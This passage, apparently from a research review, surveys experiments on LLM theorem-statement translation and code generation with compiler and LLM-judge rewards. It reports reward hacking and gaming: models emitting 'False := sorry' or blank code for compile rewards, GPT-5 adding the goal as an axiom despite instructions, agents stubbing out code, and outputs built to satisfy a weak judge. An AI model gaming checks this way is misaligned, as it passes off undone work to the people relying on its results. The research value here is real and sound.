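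The next table follows each problem from the single attempt to the retry run. Its last column combines the two kinds of output that do not compile, and its entries are calculated from the published transitions and totals.

| After one attempt | Success after retries | Semantic-only failure after retries | Does not compile after retries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success (95) | 92 | 3 | 0 |
| Semantic-only failure (16) | 14 | 2 | 0 |
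| Type-only failure (61) | 23 | 1 | 37 |
| Both (14) | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The bottom two rows suggest that getting a statement to compile usually doesn't change its meaning. Among the translations that newly compile, 23 of the 24 that had the right meaning still have it, and four of the six that had the wrong meaning are still wrong. Four of the eight new semantic-only failures in the table are therefore old misreadings that the compiler had rejected for another reason. The numbers are small, though, and a language model judged the meanings.

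### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Feedback appears to have opposite effects in the two studies. In the first, the share of compiling outputs that are unfaithful rises from 17% (9 of 54) to 37% (76 of 203). In the second, it falls from 14% (16 of 111) to 7% (10 of 141).

The fall in the second study comes entirely from problems where the model's single attempt had already compiled. All 111 of these also compile in the retry run, but only 5 are unfaithful, down from 16. Error messages are an unlikely cause. A first attempt that compiles produces no errors and ends the process, so if the model had written the same 16 wrong statements again, it would have kept them. Either the model wrote something different or the judge graded the same text differently. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the change, because 14 outputs improved and only 3 got worse. A difference in the prompts might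 be responsible, but the published results are not enough to tell.

The effect of feedback should show up in the problems that newly compile. The second study has 30 of these, and 5 (17%) are unfaithful, about the same share as among outputs that compiled at the first attempt. In the first study, feedback alone added 149 compiling outputs and 67 rejected ones, or 45%. The difference between the studies is therefore between 17% and 45%, and it has several possible causes.

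**The model** seems to matter most. Zhang and colleagues also ran their agent, with all three tools, on Gemini-2.5-Pro. Compared with a single attempt by Gemini, the agent raised the number of compiling outputs from 65 to 172, and the number of these that the judges rejected rose from 3 to 25. The judges therefore rejected about 21% of the additional compiling outputs, compared with 40% for GPT-5.2 with the same tools. The problems and judges were the same, so changing the model removes most of the difference between the studies. With Gemini, the unfaithful share of compiling outputs still rose from 5% to 15%.

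The two studies differed in how much repair they involved. Only 24% of GPT-5.2's statements compiled unaided, and the model could then take up to 24 steps. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, 60% compiled at first, and the model had three retries. Even within the second study, statements that needed repair were unfaithful more often. With structured retry, 5 of the 94 statements that compiled at once were unfaithful (5%), compared with 6 of the 46 that compiled after a revision (13%).

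Subject matter has some influence. In the first study, the unfaithful share with feedback ranges from 23% in complex analysis to 41% in real analysis. But when DeepSeek V4-Pro translated miniF2F's school and competition problems in one attempt, 13% of its compiling outputs were unfaithful, almost the same as the 14% on ProofNet#. Dai and colleagues did not use their main judge to score retries on miniF2F.

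In the first study, the unfaithful share still rises when only translation errors that survived review are counted, from 13% for GPT-5.2 without tools to 27% for the full agent, so strict judging does not fully explain the rise. The fall in the second study is less certain. If tree edit distance replaces the language-model judge, the share rises from 26% to 42%, but that measure penalises harmless rewriting, so the language model is probably closer to the truth.

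Dai and colleagues' judge saw a trusted Lean translation as a reference, while Zhang and colleagues' judges saw only the English source. The translating models saw no reference in either study, so this difference can affect only the grading. It did affect the grading, since the two semantic-only failures that persisted through the retries are the exercises with faulty references. Neither study graded the same outputs with and without a reference, so the full effect is unknown.

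### When the model also writes the axioms

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested whether models exploit the compiler's inability to check meaning, which neither of the previous experiments did. It used logic problems, where a model has more freedom to cheat. Each problem gives premises and a conclusion in English, and the answer is True, False or Uncertain. The model invents its own vocabulary and writes the premises as axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. It then tries to prove the conclusion or its negation.

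A model could cheat by adding an axiom that is not among the premises. In ordinary mathematics, a program can flag an unexpected axiom as a warning sign, but here every premise is an axiom, so Lean cannot distinguish a real premise from an invented one. Kim and colleagues call an error formalization gaming if it lets a proof compile that would not compile under a faithful translation. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it does not require evidence of intent.

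They tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 problems, 203 from a dataset called FOLIO and 100 from another called Multi-LogiEval. Each model worked through every problem three times under four conditions, with up to three tries to get a file to compile:

- Baseline: the model writes the axioms, theorem and proof together and chooses its own answer.
- Directed: the model must prove a given answer or report failure. It gets each problem twice, once with True as the target and once with False.
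- Nudged: as in the directed condition, but the prompt hints that a literal translation may not be enough and gives no example of reporting failure.
- Two-stage: the model first writes the axioms and the theorem with `sorry`. It then receives this file back with instructions to add a proof and leave everything else unchanged.

The table shows how often a compiled proof gave a wrong True or False answer on FOLIO. The percentages are calculated from the published counts and include attempts that did not compile.

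| Condition | Attempts per model | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 609 | 21 (3.4%) | 20 (3.3%) |
| Directed | 1,218 | 40 (3.3%) | 38 (3.1%) |
| Nudged | 1,218 | 59 (4.8%) | 40 (3.3%) |
| Two-stage | 609 | 111 (18.2%) | 72 (11.8%) |

In the three single-pass conditions, Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming. When the models could not find a proof, they usually reported the failure. On Multi-LogiEval, where every correct answer is yes or no, both models still answered Uncertain about 27% of the time in the baseline condition. Claude Opus 4.5 judged the translation faithful in 95 of the 124 wrong answers it examined from these conditions. The nudge may have had a small effect, since 17 of 49 wrong answers in that condition involved an unfaithful translation, compared with 12 of 75 in the other two.

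The directed and nudged conditions also test whether the axioms are faithful, since a faithful set should not allow proofs of both True and False unless the premises contradict each other. On FOLIO, both proofs succeeded for 7 to 11 problems, depending on the model and condition. Most of these problems had contradictory premises or a wrong label, and without them 0 to 4 remained. On Multi-LogiEval, both proofs succeeded for 3 to 11 problems, some because the questions were ambiguous and some because the translations were unfaithful.

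In the two-stage condition, by contrast, the models had to prove a statement they had already fixed, and GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts despite explicit instructions not to. The judge sorted 105 of these, after two attempts on faulty problems were excluded. In 59, GPT-5 had added the conclusion itself as an axiom. In another 17 it had added common knowledge that the premises do not mention, in 13 it had invented facts, and in 12 it had added axioms that contradicted others, which makes anything provable. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once.

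GPT-5 seems to have added axioms as a last resort. On 73 problems, it added them in some runs but not in others. The runs with added axioms took 2.06 tries to compile on average, and the others took 1.31. The experiment's design may have encouraged this, because a model that found a gap in its own axioms could not go back and correct them.

DeepSeek-R1's documented errors were in the translation itself. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most medals in the last summer Olympics. A proof needs an extra rule linking the place to the event. In simplified form, the two models translated the problem like this:

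```lean
-- GPT-5: the premise is about a place, the conclusion about an event
axiom premise : WonMostMedalsInLocation US Tokyo
theorem goal  : WonMostMedalsInEvent US LastOlympics := sorry

-- DeepSeek-R1: the premise is identical to the conclusion
axiom premise : WonMostMedals US LastOlympics
theorem goal  : WonMostMedals US LastOlympics := sorry
```

GPT-5's translation was faithful but left the theorem unprovable, so in the second stage it added the conclusion as an axiom. The file compiled, but GPT-5 still answered Uncertain, apparently because it treated the axiom as illegitimate. A count of compiled proofs would have included this file as a success. DeepSeek-R1 wrote in its reasoning that reading the premise as a statement about the event would make the theorem trivial, then chose that reading and answered True.

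A program can detect what GPT-5 did by comparing the axioms before and after the proof stage, which is how Kim and colleagues found the 107 cases. This comparison misses DeepSeek-R1's error because the axioms never changed, and the language-model judge missed it too. The judge also missed a baseline case in which DeepSeek-R1 turned "a design by Max" into a design that Max adores. Kim and colleagues checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand and found six errors it had missed.

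The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only the kinds of gaming that these checks can detect. The study mainly examined wrong answers, contradictory proofs and altered axioms, along with a sample of correct answers. A mistranslation that happens to give the right answer triggers none of the first three checks. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Ruling out type errors while the model writes

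In all of these experiments, the model finishes a file before the compiler rejects it. Type-constrained decoding applies the type rules while the model is writing. After each token, a small piece of program text, a checker determines whether the program so far can still be completed into a well-typed one. If it can't, the model has to choose another token. Mündler and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built such a checker for a large part of TypeScript, a typed version of JavaScript.

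Programming tasks come with tests, so the effect on correctness is easier to measure than in statement translation. Mündler and colleagues tested six open models with 2 to 34 billion parameters on two sets of short tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They kept every program that compiled without the constraint and regenerated the rest with it. The table gives the fall in compile errors and the rise in programs that pass all tests, both as percentage points of all programs. The falls are calculated from the published error counts.

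| Model | HumanEval: fewer compile errors | HumanEval: more correct | MBPP: fewer compile errors | MBPP: more correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.3 | 1.1 | 10.4 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 3.3 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 9.1 | 2.4 | 10.2 | 3.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Average | 5.2 | 1.9 | 5.7 | 1.8 |

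The constraint removed about three quarters of the compile errors on HumanEval and more than half on MBPP, but only about a third of the repaired programs were correct. That proportion depends strongly on the model. The repaired programs passed the tests in 17 of 26 cases for Gemma 2 27B and 15 of 21 for Qwen2.5 32B. The smallest model gained little. About 12% of its repaired HumanEval programs were correct, compared with about 35% of those that compiled unaided, probably because a program with a type error often has other faults.

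The constraint works best when the type error is the only thing wrong. In one task, DeepSeek Coder wrote a correct loop to find a number's largest divisor but did not return a value if the loop found no divisor. The checker prevented the function from ending without a return value, and the model added `return 1`, which was correct.

By regenerating only failed programs, Mündler and colleagues protected the programs that already compiled. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested the same method on the same models but applied the constraint to every program from the start. Correctness then fell in almost every setting. These are three of their results on HumanEval, where temperature is the amount of randomness in the model's choices:

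| Model and temperature | Compile, unconstrained | Compile, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, 0.1 | 98.1% | 90.9% | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| CodeLlama 34B, 1.0 | 85.5% | 92.0% | 40.8% | 39.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 1.0 | 83.3% | 87.6% | 28.5% | 26.6% |

In the last two rows, the constraint raised the compile rate by 4 to 7 points. Correctness fell slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Qwen2.5 did worse on both measures.

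This happens because the checker does not cover all of TypeScript and so rejects some valid programs. Of the 4,231 programs that Gemma 2 2B wrote without the constraint and that compiled, the checker would have rejected 982 (23%). One of these programs counts palindromes by calling `isPalindrome`, a function it defines further down. TypeScript allows this, but the checker does not support it. Under the constraint, the model had already written `is` when the checker ruled out the rest of the name, so it continued with `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The finished program compiles but gives wrong answers. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time.

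Better engineering can therefore fix an incomplete checker, which is a separate problem from a type checker's inability to check meaning. When Biagiola and colleagues switched to TOML, a simple configuration file format whose grammar a checker can cover completely, constrained output was correct more often than unconstrained output. The relative gain ranged from 2.5% for a 32-billion-parameter model to 54% for one with 2 billion.

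Even a complete type checker can only exclude ill-typed programs, and the most likely well-typed alternative may also be wrong. *TyFlow* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CodeT5, asked for a Java program that returns the first odd number in a list, used a variable that did not exist. With a type constraint, the model produced a well-typed program that was still incorrect. It had given the right expression a low probability, possibly because it had not learned that Java automatically converts the list's number objects to plain integers. TyFlow instead trains a model to build each program together with a proof that its types are correct. This eliminated type errors under the typing rules the team implemented, and more programs passed all their tests.

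Other successors enforce conditions beyond types. *ChopChop* (2025) can restrict a model to programs equivalent to a given reference program, under a chosen set of rewriting rules. *AGDecode* (2026) lets users write their own conditions and passes them to automatic solvers during generation. A decoder can use such conditions to exclude some programs that are well typed but wrong, provided that someone has first written a correct formal specification of what the program should do.

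## Training experiments with compilation in the reward

Retries, search and constrained decoding change a model's output on one problem without changing its parameters. Training with compilation in the reward changes the parameters, which affects the model's output on every later problem. A weakness in the reward can therefore do lasting damage. The simplest weakness, which researchers noticed early, is that an empty program compiles.

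### Blank programs

In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained CompCoder, a Python code generator based on the small model CodeGPT. The reward was 1 if the program compiled and −1 if it did not. This check was light, because Python's compiler looks mainly for syntax errors and does not check types.

A string of spaces is a valid Python program, so a model can earn the full reward by writing nothing. In code completion, where the model continues a function that someone has started, adding nothing also works if the given part already compiles. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues counted blank outputs as failures, set a minimum length, and subtracted a penalty from the reward:

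reward = *r* − β log(π(*t*) / ρ(*t*))

Here *r* is the compiler's verdict, π(*t*) is the probability of output *t* under the model being trained, ρ(*t*) is its probability under a reference copy from before this stage, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the reference copy writes a blank output once in 1,000 tries and the model being trained does so half the time. With β = 0.2, the penalty is 0.2 × log 500 ≈ 1.24, which more than cancels the reward of 1.

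The penalty discourages rare tricks, but it does not help the model choose between two common outputs that both compile. For a fixed reference copy, the best policy multiplies each output's probability under that copy by *e*^(*r*/β) and rescales. All compiling outputs have the same *r*, so their probabilities relative to each other stay the same, as they do under filtering.

| Task and model | Compile rate | Edit similarity |
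|---|---|---|
| Completing 25 tokens, CodeGPT | 46.8% | 64.5 |
| Completing 25 tokens, with the compile reward | 76.5% | 64.7 |
| Completing 25 tokens, full CompCoder | 94.5% | 64.5 |
| Writing a function from a description, CodeGPT | 70.3% | 61.8 |
| Writing a function from a description, full CompCoder | 96.2% | 62.7 |

The full version adds a classifier that picks, from five candidates, the one most likely to compile. Edit similarity measures how few character changes would turn the output into the original code. In code completion, the compile rate doubled but edit similarity hardly changed. Wang and colleagues fairly take this as a sign that training did no harm, but it also means the outputs got hardly any closer to the intended code. Since fixing a missing bracket changes only one character, the measure cannot show how many of the newly compiling programs are correct. Wang and colleagues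 acknowledge in their conclusion that compiling does not guarantee correctness, and they propose unit tests as the next step.

Much of the later work on code did take that step. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends basing the reward on running the program whenever tests or a similar check exist. Without such a check, a model can again earn reward for code that compiles but doesn't work. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model built small web apps and was rewarded only by a compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. The compile rate reached about 74%, but the apps displayed a blank page. One output, for a crop rotation planner, began with a plausible heading and layout and then turned into repeated, meaningless words. Adding a language-model judge that read the code got rid of these outputs.

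### Removing one check at a time

Statement translation has no tests to run, so a reward that checks meaning needs a soft verifier. Huang and colleagues gave a reward of 1 only if Lean accepted the output and a judge, DeepSeek-V3, found it consistent with the source. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 859 problem statements from miniF2F and ProofNet, without the reference translations, for three passes with four sampled outputs per problem. They then repeated the training with each check removed. The results are for ProofNet, where less than 7% of the untrained model's outputs compiled.

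| Reward | Compile | Judged consistent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% | 0% |
| Both checks | 35.58% | 57.14% | 26.15% |

With the compiler alone, the model soon wrote the same irrelevant statement for every problem. One problem asks for a proof that a holomorphic function with constant imaginary part is constant. The model's answer was:

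```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

The name is vaguely related to the problem, but the statement is `False`, which has no proof. With `sorry` in place of the proof, it still gets the full reward, as `True` would.

Two features of the experiment probably made this collapse more likely. The untrained model's real translations rarely compiled, so short, empty statements could account for much of the early reward. Huang and colleagues also left out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, the main safeguard in CompCoder.

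When the reward came from the judge alone, the model copied English text from the problem into its answer, and only one of the 371 outputs compiled. The judge accepted three quarters of these answers, even though its instructions were to reject anything empty or in a strange format. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) found a similar weakness in a reward based on back-translation without a compiler. The back-translating model sometimes repeated the original English word for word, which gave a perfect score however bad the Lean was. The paper names compiler feedback as the most important addition. A compile check in the reward therefore helps partly by stopping the model from satisfying the judge with something that isn't Lean.

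With both checks, about 26% of outputs passed, 9% compiled with the wrong meaning, and 31% had the right meaning according to the judge but did not compile. The last figure may be too high because the judge readily accepted plain English. If it is roughly right, more of this model's translations still failed because of technical errors than because of misreadings.

Passing both checks is still no guarantee of a good translation. The sample output that Huang and colleagues print for this reward, on the same problem about holomorphic functions, has this form when shortened:

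```lean
theorem f_is_constant {f : ℂ → ℂ}
  (h_hol : ∀ U : Set ℂ, IsOpen U ∧ ...)                   -- every set is open
  (h_im  : ∀ z w : ℂ, f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w))    -- true of any function
  : ∀ z w : ℂ, f z = f w := sorry
```

In the problem, the function is holomorphic on some open set. The translation instead assumes that every set of complex numbers is open, which is false because a single point is not open. No function can meet this hypothesis, so the statement is vacuous and no more useful than `False`, although it is much closer to the problem. The other hypothesis should make the imaginary part constant, but it requires only that equal values have equal imaginary parts.

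### A weaker judge leaves a larger gap

Huang and colleagues also replaced the judge in the reward, DeepSeek-V3, with the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, which rejects fewer wrong translations. They tested the resulting models on 1,000 textbook problems that were not in the training data, and used Qwen2.5-7B to grade all the outputs. This comparison gives the clearest evidence in this group of experiments on how the judge's quality affects the gap. The gaps and shares are calculated from the published rates.

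| Training of the Qwen coding model | Compile rate | Faithfulness rate | Gap (points) | Faithful share of compiling outputs | Gap with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, examples in the prompt | 3.7% | 2.4% | 1.3 | 65% | – |
| Imitation of about 25,000 pairs | 20.4% | 7.5% | 12.9 | 37% | 42.4 |
| Both checks, DeepSeek-V3 as judge | 18.6% | 9.6% | 9.0 | 52% | 33.1 |
| Both checks, Qwen2.5-7B as judge | 28.5% | 11.7% | 16.8 | 41% | 48.5 |

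Training with the weaker judge produced more compiling outputs, but a smaller share of them were faithful. The resulting model has the highest single-attempt faithfulness rate in the table, though that figure could be inflated because the same judge supplied both the reward and the grades. With sixteen attempts, the model trained with DeepSeek-V3 was ahead, at 33.6% against 31.3%, even though the grading may have favored the other model.

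The reward with DeepSeek-V3 led to a smaller gap than imitation did, and a slightly lower compile rate. So a compile check in the reward doesn't have to widen the gap, as long as the judge is good enough and wrong translations get no reward.

### Did training exploit the judge?

A rising score from a model judge can mean that translations are improving or that the translator has learned to make errors the judge misses. To find out which, Huang and colleagues reviewed by hand 100 outputs from their trained model and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an existing translator trained by imitation. They then compared their acceptance rates with Qwen2.5-7B's. The rates cover only outputs that compile.

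| Translator | Accepted by hand | Accepted by the model judge | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAutoformalizer | 25.0% | 37.4% | 12.4 |
| Qwen model trained with both checks | 38.8% | 50.4% | 11.6 |

If reinforcement learning had taught the model to exploit the judge, the judge should overrate the model's outputs more than RAutoformalizer's. It overrates both by almost the same amount, so Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking.

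The comparison is well designed and the conclusion is reasonable, but the samples are small. Even if the judge and the reviewers disagreed as rarely as these percentages allow, the gap between the two differences would be uncertain by about 9 percentage points either way, so the experiment could have missed moderate exploitation. Some of the percentages also cannot come from exactly 100 outputs, so the true sample sizes are unclear.

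Another limitation is that Qwen2.5-7B did the grading, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had supplied the reward. The hand check would therefore reveal exploitation of DeepSeek-V3 only if Qwen shared the relevant blind spots. Huang and colleagues partly addressed this by having three judges grade another model, based on DeepSeek-Math, that they had trained in the same way. On the new textbook problems, its lead over RAutoformalizer was 2.4 points with Qwen as judge, 1.1 with GPT-4o and 0.3 with DeepSeek-V3. If the model had learned to exploit DeepSeek-V3, its lead should have been largest with that judge, but it was smallest. These results also suggest that the improvement on new problems was very small, whereas on ProofNet, which was part of the training data, the lead was 9 to 12 points with every judge.

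Finding no exploitation also doesn't show that the judge is accurate. The reviewers accepted fewer than four in ten of the trained model's compiling outputs. If both percentages refer to the same outputs, at least 23% of the outputs the judge accepted were wrong. A model can be rewarded for such errors without learning anything new about the judge, by continuing to make mistakes it made before training.

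In 2026, Pu and colleagues trained MathForm with the same all-or-nothing rule, which requires passing both checks, and used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. They kept only groups that contained both successes and failures, because GRPO advantages are zero when all rewards in a group are equal.

### Partial credit and the data-overlap study

Su and colleagues replaced the judge's yes-or-no verdict with a score from 0 to 1. An output that does not compile gets a reward of 0. If an output compiles, Gemini Flash 3 scores it against a reference translation, and that score is the reward. The model being trained never receives the reference.

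Su and colleagues studied whether the problems used for reinforcement learning should be new to the model. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 20,000 pairs of English and Lean statements. They then trained copies of the fine-tuned model with GRPO on about 16,000 problems, of which none, 30% or all came from the fine-tuning set. They also trained the original model with GRPO alone. Where a problem asked for a value, they added the answer to the prompt so that the model only had to translate.

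The tests were Gaokao-Formal, with 495 problems from China's university entrance examination, and PutnamBench, with 672 problems from the Putnam competition. An output counts as faithful if it compiles and scores at least 0.7. All rates are for one attempt. The last two rows show existing specialised translators.

| Recipe | Gaokao: compile | Gaokao: faithful | Gaokao: gap | Putnam: compile | Putnam: faithful | Putnam: gap |
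|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 19.9% | 10.2% | 9.7 | 11.3% | 3.3% | 8.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | 61.8% | 41.0% | 20.8 | 28.5% | 14.3% | 14.2 |
| GRPO only | 50.9% | 28.1% | 22.8 | 36.1% | 11.9% | 24.2 |
| Both, 0% overlap | 77.6% | 51.4% | 26.2 | 47.9% | 23.6% | 24.3 |
| Both, 30% overlap | 76.4% | 48.6% | 27.8 | 46.4% | 22.9% | 23.5 |
| Both, 100% overlap | 62.9% | 40.6% | 22.3 | 29.1% | 14.7% | 14.4 |
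| Kimina-Autoformalizer 7B | 84.2% | 44.6% | 39.6 | 53.5% | 36.8% | 16.7 |
| Mathesis 7B | 84.1% | 49.8% | 34.3 | 63.0% | 43.0% | 20.0 |

GRPO on new problems improved the fine-tuned model considerably. On Gaokao-Formal, the compile rate rose by 15.8 points and faithfulness by 10.4, which widened the gap between them from 20.8 to 26.2 points. When the GRPO problems fully overlapped with the fine-tuning problems, GRPO achieved almost nothing. Su and colleagues suspect that the model already earned close to the maximum reward on problems it had seen, though they note that new problems may help just by adding variety. The run with 30% overlap had the highest reward during training but did worse in the tests than the run with no overlap, so the training reward was a poor guide to which recipe was best.

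Although the gap widened, the share of compiling outputs that were faithful, calculated from the table, barely changed during GRPO on new problems. It stayed at 66% on Gaokao-Formal and went from 50% to 49% on PutnamBench. GRPO therefore produced more compiling outputs of the same average quality, as filtering by compilation would have done, even though the reward included a judge of meaning. The earlier fine-tuning on correct examples had raised the share from 51% to 66% on Gaokao-Formal and from 29% to 50% on PutnamBench. GRPO without fine-tuning raised it by only about 4 points on each.

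Partial credit may explain why the judge had so little effect on the share. Suppose four of eight outputs fail to compile and score 0, two compile with a meaningful error and score 0.5, and two are faithful and score 1. The average reward is 0.375, so the wrong statements that compile score above average, and training makes them more likely. The false version of Putnam A6 in the worked example, which scored 0.5, came from the model trained with 30% overlap.

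Even a statement with little merit earns more than one that doesn't compile. Another Putnam problem concerns a sequence of positive numbers *a*ₙ and asks for a proof that

lim sup *n*((1 + *a*ₙ₊₁)/*a*ₙ − 1) ≥ 1.

The limit superior is the largest value that the expression keeps coming close to. One translation states that the expression converges to 1, which is much stronger than the source. It also misplaces a bracket, turning (1 + *a*ₙ₊₁)/*a*ₙ into 1 + *a*ₙ₊₁/*a*ₙ. If every *a*ₙ is 1, the translated expression equals *n* and grows without limit, so the translated theorem is false. The judge identified the convergence error but not the misplaced bracket, and gave a score of 0.1. A correct translation with one misspelt Mathlib name would have received 0.

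GRPO's benefit on Gaokao-Formal almost disappears when the model gets eight attempts instead of one. At least one attempt is faithful for 72.7% of problems with GRPO on new data, compared with 70.9% with fine-tuning alone. So on this set, GRPO mostly made the model produce faithful outputs more often for problems where it already produced them occasionally. The difference is larger on PutnamBench, the harder set, at 43.0% compared with 34.2%.

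On Gaokao-Formal, the two external models have the highest compile rates and the largest gaps between compile rate and faithfulness rate. Kimina-Autoformalizer's compile rate is 6.6 points higher than that of the best Qwen recipe, but its faithfulness rate is 6.8 points lower. On PutnamBench, both external models have higher rates on both measures, and more than two thirds of their compiling outputs are faithful. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of a reward, because the external models had different training data and were sampled at a lower temperature.

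### Partial credit in code repair

Experiments on repairing code that fails to compile allow a more direct comparison of rewards. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model as an agent that edits a code repository until it builds. An agent can remove the error message by deleting the code that causes it or replacing a function with a stub that does nothing. A stronger model, Kimi-K2.5, therefore judged whether each repair did the same thing as the developer's own repair.

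When only compilation earned a reward, the compile rate rose quickly and then fell back, and the share of correct repairs stagnated or slightly declined. This result is milder than the collapse to `False`, perhaps because the starting model already repaired 38.5% of cases correctly. With a reward of 0.5 for compiling and 1 for a correct repair, correctness rose to 48.0%, which was 38 points below the compile rate of 86.3%.

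Li and colleagues also trained a copy without partial credit, starting from a checkpoint partway through that run. It ended at 47.5% correct and 84.3% compiling. They conclude that partial credit supports stable training, and the copy without it finished fewer runs normally. But correctness differed by only two of the 400 test cases, and the gap between compiling and correct was slightly smaller without partial credit, at 37 points. Partial credit may have kept the faithful share flat in the study by Su and colleagues, but it made little difference here.

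Another option is to pay for compilation only after some evidence of meaning. In *CCrepairBench* (2025), which covers C++ repairs, the reward is the judge's score plus a bonus for compiling, and the bonus applies only if the judge's score is above zero. The rewards treat the main kinds of output as follows:

| Reward | Does not compile | Compiles, judged wrong | Compiles, judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
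| Wang and colleagues, before the penalty | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues, Pu and colleagues | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Su and colleagues | 0 | Judge's score, often above 0 | Judge's score, up to 1 |
| Li and colleagues | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| *CCrepairBench* | Judge's score | 0 | Judge's score plus bonus, up to 1 |

Only the last of these rewards gives credit for code that has the right idea but does not compile. In statement translation, where such outputs are common, this credit could help a model keep interpreting problems correctly while it learns Mathlib's names. It would also bring back some of the incentive to write text that the judge scores highly but that isn't valid Lean.

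### Easy components in a combined reward

Programmers can also add several rewards together, so that a model gets some credit for tidy code before it can write correct code. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, tested this on DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder, two 7-billion-parameter diffusion models, which write a program by filling in masked tokens over many steps. They used five rewards, first separately and then in combination:

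- Format: the answer contains code that a program can extract.
- Syntax: the code is grammatical Python.
- Static checking: the score from Pylint, a tool that looks for undefined names, unreachable code and poor style without running the program.
- Similarity: the code resembles a reference solution.
- Tests: the share of unit tests that the code passes.

A problem counts as solved only if three sampled programs all pass every test. LiveCodeBench is harder than HumanEval. These are the percentages solved after training with a single reward:

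| Reward | DiffuCoder, HumanEval | DiffuCoder, LiveCodeBench | Dream-Coder, HumanEval | Dream-Coder, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | 53.9 | 14.9 | 69.1 | 3.6 |
| Format | 65.2 | 14.0 | 68.3 | 8.1 |
| Syntax | 52.0 | 7.3 | 67.5 | 7.7 |
| Static checking | 67.1 | 15.5 | 70.9 | 4.0 |
| Similarity | 65.7 | 13.8 | 70.3 | 7.5 |

The syntax reward, the closest to a bare compile check, gave DiffuCoder its worst results on both benchmarks. Static checking with Pylint gave it the best results, which is evidence against the claim that rewarding form is always bad. Pylint doesn't check whether a program solves the task, yet training on its score led to more correct programs than training on tests did. The models rarely passed any tests because the training problems were hard, so the test reward gave them little to learn from. Pylint's graded score could still distinguish a program with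 an undefined variable from a clean one.

The advantage of static checking may be smaller than it looks. The format reward reaches its maximum almost immediately and then has little influence, so DiffuCoder's 65.2% with this reward may be close to its score without reinforcement learning. In that case, static checking added about two points on HumanEval, and training on tests lowered the score. For Dream-Coder, static checking gave the best result on HumanEval but nearly the worst on LiveCodeBench.

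When Ouyang and colleagues added rewards together, the format and syntax components quickly rose to near their maximum, while the test component stayed low and erratic. Each extra component increased the total reward, but mostly not the number of programs that passed their tests. On LiveCodeBench, DiffuCoder solved 14.9% of problems when the tests were the only reward, and only 8.4–10.8% with the five combinations. Dream-Coder solved 3.6% with the tests alone and up to 11.1% with a combination.

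Ouyang and colleagues call this pattern reward dominance and recommend weighting the components or making some conditional on others. But a component's size matters less than how much it varies. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so if all ten programs are grammatical, the syntax reward cancels out, regardless of its size. A component like the Pylint score still varies, so when every program in a group fails every test, it alone can determine which programs the model learns from. A rising total is therefore an unreliable sign of progress on the task, and researchers need to track the test component separately.

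### Small models, short runs and shared judges

The Lean models in these reward experiments have between 2 and 8 billion parameters, and the two main studies used short training runs. Huang and colleagues made three passes over 859 statements, and Su and colleagues made one pass over their problems. Su and colleagues suggest that the model trained with GRPO alone was still improving when training ended, so its final gap is unknown. They also trained each recipe only once, as did Ouyang and colleagues, who used a single random seed. Differences of a point or two between recipes could be due to chance, although the 10-point gain on Gaokao-Formal probably is not.

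Using the same or related judges for training and grading is a more serious problem for measuring the gap. Su and colleagues used Gemini Flash 3 for both and did not compare its scores with human ones. If training taught the model to make errors that Gemini misses, those errors would count as faithful and the true gap would be larger than 26.2 points. Pu and colleagues trained with gpt-oss-20b and graded with gpt-oss-120b, which is from the same family and may well miss some of the same errors. Huang and colleagues' results are better protected because they used judges from different companies in their main runs and added a hand check, though a small one.

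The effect of a compile-only reward on a strong translator is also unclear. GPT-6 Astra's translations compiled 94% of the time in the textbook comparison. At that rate, all eight outputs would compile in about 61% of groups even if every problem were equally hard, and those groups would provide no training signal. The pressure towards empty statements would therefore be weaker than it was for a model whose translations initially compiled less than 7% of the time. None of these studies tested whether it would be weak enough to be harmless, which could be done by training the same capable Lean model with and without a judge in the reward and having people grade the results.

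## Training runs on verified programs: specifications that say too little

A program verifier is a stronger hard verifier than a type checker because it proves that code meets its specification on every allowed input. But if a program satisfies both a precise specification and one that requires almost nothing, the verifier accepts it with either one, and a reward based on that verdict is the same in both cases.

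### What Dafny proves

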